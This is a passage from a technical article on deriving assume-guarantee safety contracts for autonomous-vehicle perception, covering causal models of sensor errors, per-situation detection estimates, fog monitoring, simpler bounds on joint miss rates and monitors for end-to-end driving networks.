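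Fei and colleagues tried the model in three scenarios. When the car approached a stationary vehicle in the dark, the camera lost the vehicle intermittently, but the car braked almost as it did with a perfect sensor. When the car followed a moving vehicle through fog and rain, its speed was also nearly the same as with a perfect sensor, although its acceleration became jerky. In the third scenario, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed another one in front of it. The camera merged the two into one object that seemed closer than either vehicle was, so the car braked unnecessarily.

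This shows why a miss rate alone is not enough for a contract. The car tolerated many short gaps in detection but reacted badly to a merged object. However, this tolerance may depend on how long the gaps last, and a model that draws a new error at every time step will produce gaps that are too short.

The network comes from system specifications, an analysis of known failure modes, physics, and engineering assumptions. The team has not yet calibrated it against sensor data and gives no probability of a collision. The paper says such errors bring simulations closer to physical tests, but reports no comparison with test-track results.

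### Contracts for separate driving situations

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) is the closest work to the whole procedure, but it has no causal graph. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, gives a component one probabilistic guarantee for each, and weights the guarantees by how often each situation occurs. The method updates both the guarantees and the weights as data arrive from the road. The component can collect these data in shadow mode, where its output doesn't influence the car.

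For each situation, the method counts $r$ successes and $s$ failures. It starts from a neutral assumption, estimates the success rate as $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$, and assigns an uncertainty of $2/(r+s+2)$. Herd and colleagues tested the method with the YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a large collection of labelled driving images.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
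|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The detector found only five of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues give this situation as an example that needs more testing because its uncertainty is high. But even 45% is far below the rate on clear days, so the data already point to a weakness in the detector.

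Estimates for small groups are also sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose someone wrongly labels 22 of the clear-day people, about 0.5% of them, as being in fog at dawn. If the detector found them at the usual clear-day rate, the estimate for fog at dawn would rise from 25% to 44%, and by the formula above its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.043. Herd and colleagues conclude from their own test that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not cause overconfidence, but this seems too optimistic for rare situations.

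A causal graph would help in choosing the situations, which people do by hand here, and in setting the weights. The general method multiplies separate beliefs about weather, wind and time of day as if these were independent, although fog is more common at dawn. Herd and colleagues evaluate one component at a time and leave composing contracts to future work.

### Monitoring the assumption

A car can detect that it is in fog, but the operator has to measure over the whole fleet whether fog makes up 6% of all driving. A stricter contract could forbid driving in fog. If the car's fog monitor detects 90% of the fog in a region where it is foggy 20% of the time, fog makes up only 2.4% of the remaining driving, and the joint miss rate is about 0.00056. That miss rate holds only if the fog that the monitor fails to detect isn't the fog in which the sensors perform worst.

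The monitor must also detect fog as the contract defines it. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that uncertainty and operating limits may have different meanings in perception models, planners, simulators, monitors and safety cases. For instance, the contract might define fog as visibility below 100 metres, while the monitor measures the contrast of the camera image, which also falls at night.

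The guarantee is harder to check than the weather. People had labelled the images in the BDD100K test, but a car on the road has no labels to show which objects it has missed. One sensor can reveal objects that the other missed, but not objects that both missed. The engineer needs to count these joint misses to find out whether fog is the only common cause. A later camera frame, another vehicle or a person who reviews the recording would have to reveal them.

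*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) combines a causal analysis of risks with the operational design domain to monitor a neural object detector during automated valet parking. Monitoring is simpler here than on public roads because the cars are slow and the area is limited.

### What is still missing from the chain

Most steps in deriving contracts from a learned causal model have now been demonstrated at least once. Giamattei and colleagues learned causal graphs of a complete driving system from simulated tests. In a doctoral thesis, Adee combined expert knowledge with data in a Bayesian network of the conditions that limit perception, and applied the framework to real-world lidar-based vehicle detection. Herd and colleagues learned guarantees from labelled driving images. Sound proof rules exist for composing contracts, and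 Watson and colleagues applied similar rules to the measured errors of a perception network.

In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) present a model designed to support more of the chain. It combines symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in one description of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. They use driving examples to show how engineers can analyse hazards and derive safety requirements from this description. They say the model also provides a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees and for monitoring on the road. Their work complements a learned model because engineers can compare a detector's failure rate, as estimated by a learned mechanism, with the rate a requirement allows.

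Two related works propose contracts, but neither derives them from a causal model learned from data. *∂CBDs* (2026) defines assume-guarantee contracts for causal block diagrams, where "causal" refers to the order in which blocks compute their signals. Nuzzo (2022), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, outlines contracts that depend on a component's environment and carry uncertainty from one level of a design to the next.

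The main gap is therefore between learning and composition. To close it, someone would have to learn the causes of a real detector's errors, write them into a contract, combine it with contracts for the planner and brakes, and compare the predicted failure rate with the measured one.

### A proof about the model

A model checker may prove that both sensors miss at most 0.45% of objects in the model, but the car's real sensors may behave differently. This limitation applies to far more than causal models. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. For nearly every type of guarantee, the most common assumptions concern how the analyst simplified the system, followed by whether the model is valid. Assumptions about perception make up a small share of those behind safety guarantees,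 which suggests that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

Engineers can respond by testing one of the model's predictions on the road. The model in the example, fitted to data with 5% fog, predicts 45 joint misses per 10,000 objects in a region with 20% fog. Engineers can drive there with a safety driver and count the joint misses. A result near 79 per 10,000 would indicate that the model is missing distance or some other common cause. This is a much stronger test than checking how well the model fits the original log, although it covers only the conditions met during the drive. Gansch, Fei, Herd and their colleagues report no test of this kind.

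### Whether a simpler bound would do

An engineer may not need the causal model. There are several ways to bound the joint miss rate in the region with 20% fog.

| What the engineer relies on | Bound on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Miss rates in fog only | 15% |
| Miss rates and the share of fog | 3.2% |
| Miss rates in fog, and independence given the weather | 2.25% |
| Miss rates, the share of fog, and independence given the weather | 0.45% |

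The 3.2% bound allows for any dependence between the sensors, so it still holds if the engineer has overlooked distance. In that case the true rate is 0.79%, and the bounds of 2.25% in fog and 0.45% overall rest on a false assumption. If the car can tolerate a joint miss rate of 5%, the simpler 3.2% bound is clearly the better choice. The causal model's overall bound is seven times tighter entirely because it assumes that the sensors err independently in any given weather, which is also the assumption most likely to be false.

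The engineer could also count how often both sensors miss the same object in fog and multiply by the share of fog. This gives the right figure, whether 0.45% or 0.79%, without assuming independence. But the result applies only to that pair of sensors. If a supplier changes one of them, someone has to test the pair again, and avoiding such tests was one reason for using contracts.

Even the simple bounds depend on knowing that fog matters and that miss rates in fog will not change. A causal model may therefore be most useful for choosing the contract's conditions, while the numbers come from direct counts and conservative ranges like those of Cleaveland and colleagues.

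### End-to-end systems

Contracts need interfaces between components. A modular system has one between the detector and the planner, but an end-to-end network may have none. Engineers could write one contract for the whole network, for instance that in daylight its planned path keeps at least a metre from pedestrians with a stated probability. They could combine this with contracts for the steering and brakes, but nearly all the difficulty would remain inside one component. Dangerous paths should also be rarer than missed detections, so learning what causes them would take more data.

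Many end-to-end systems output detected objects as well as a path. A guarantee about the detected objects helps only if the path depends on them, and DriveInsight drove almost as well without its list of obstacles. Before treating the detected objects as an interface, an engineer would have to change them and see whether the path changes as expected.

Separate monitors can create new interfaces. *UniSTPA* (2025), a safety analysis of end-to-end driving, proposes monitors for the car's motion, the quality of perception and the planned path, with a graded response to problems. A monitor like the one for the path can allow a weaker contract for the network. The network has to produce a safe path often enough, and the monitor has to catch most of the unsafe ones. The two-sensor problem arises again here, because if the network and the monitor both rely on the same camera, fog can cause an unsafe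 path and also prevent the monitor from detecting it.
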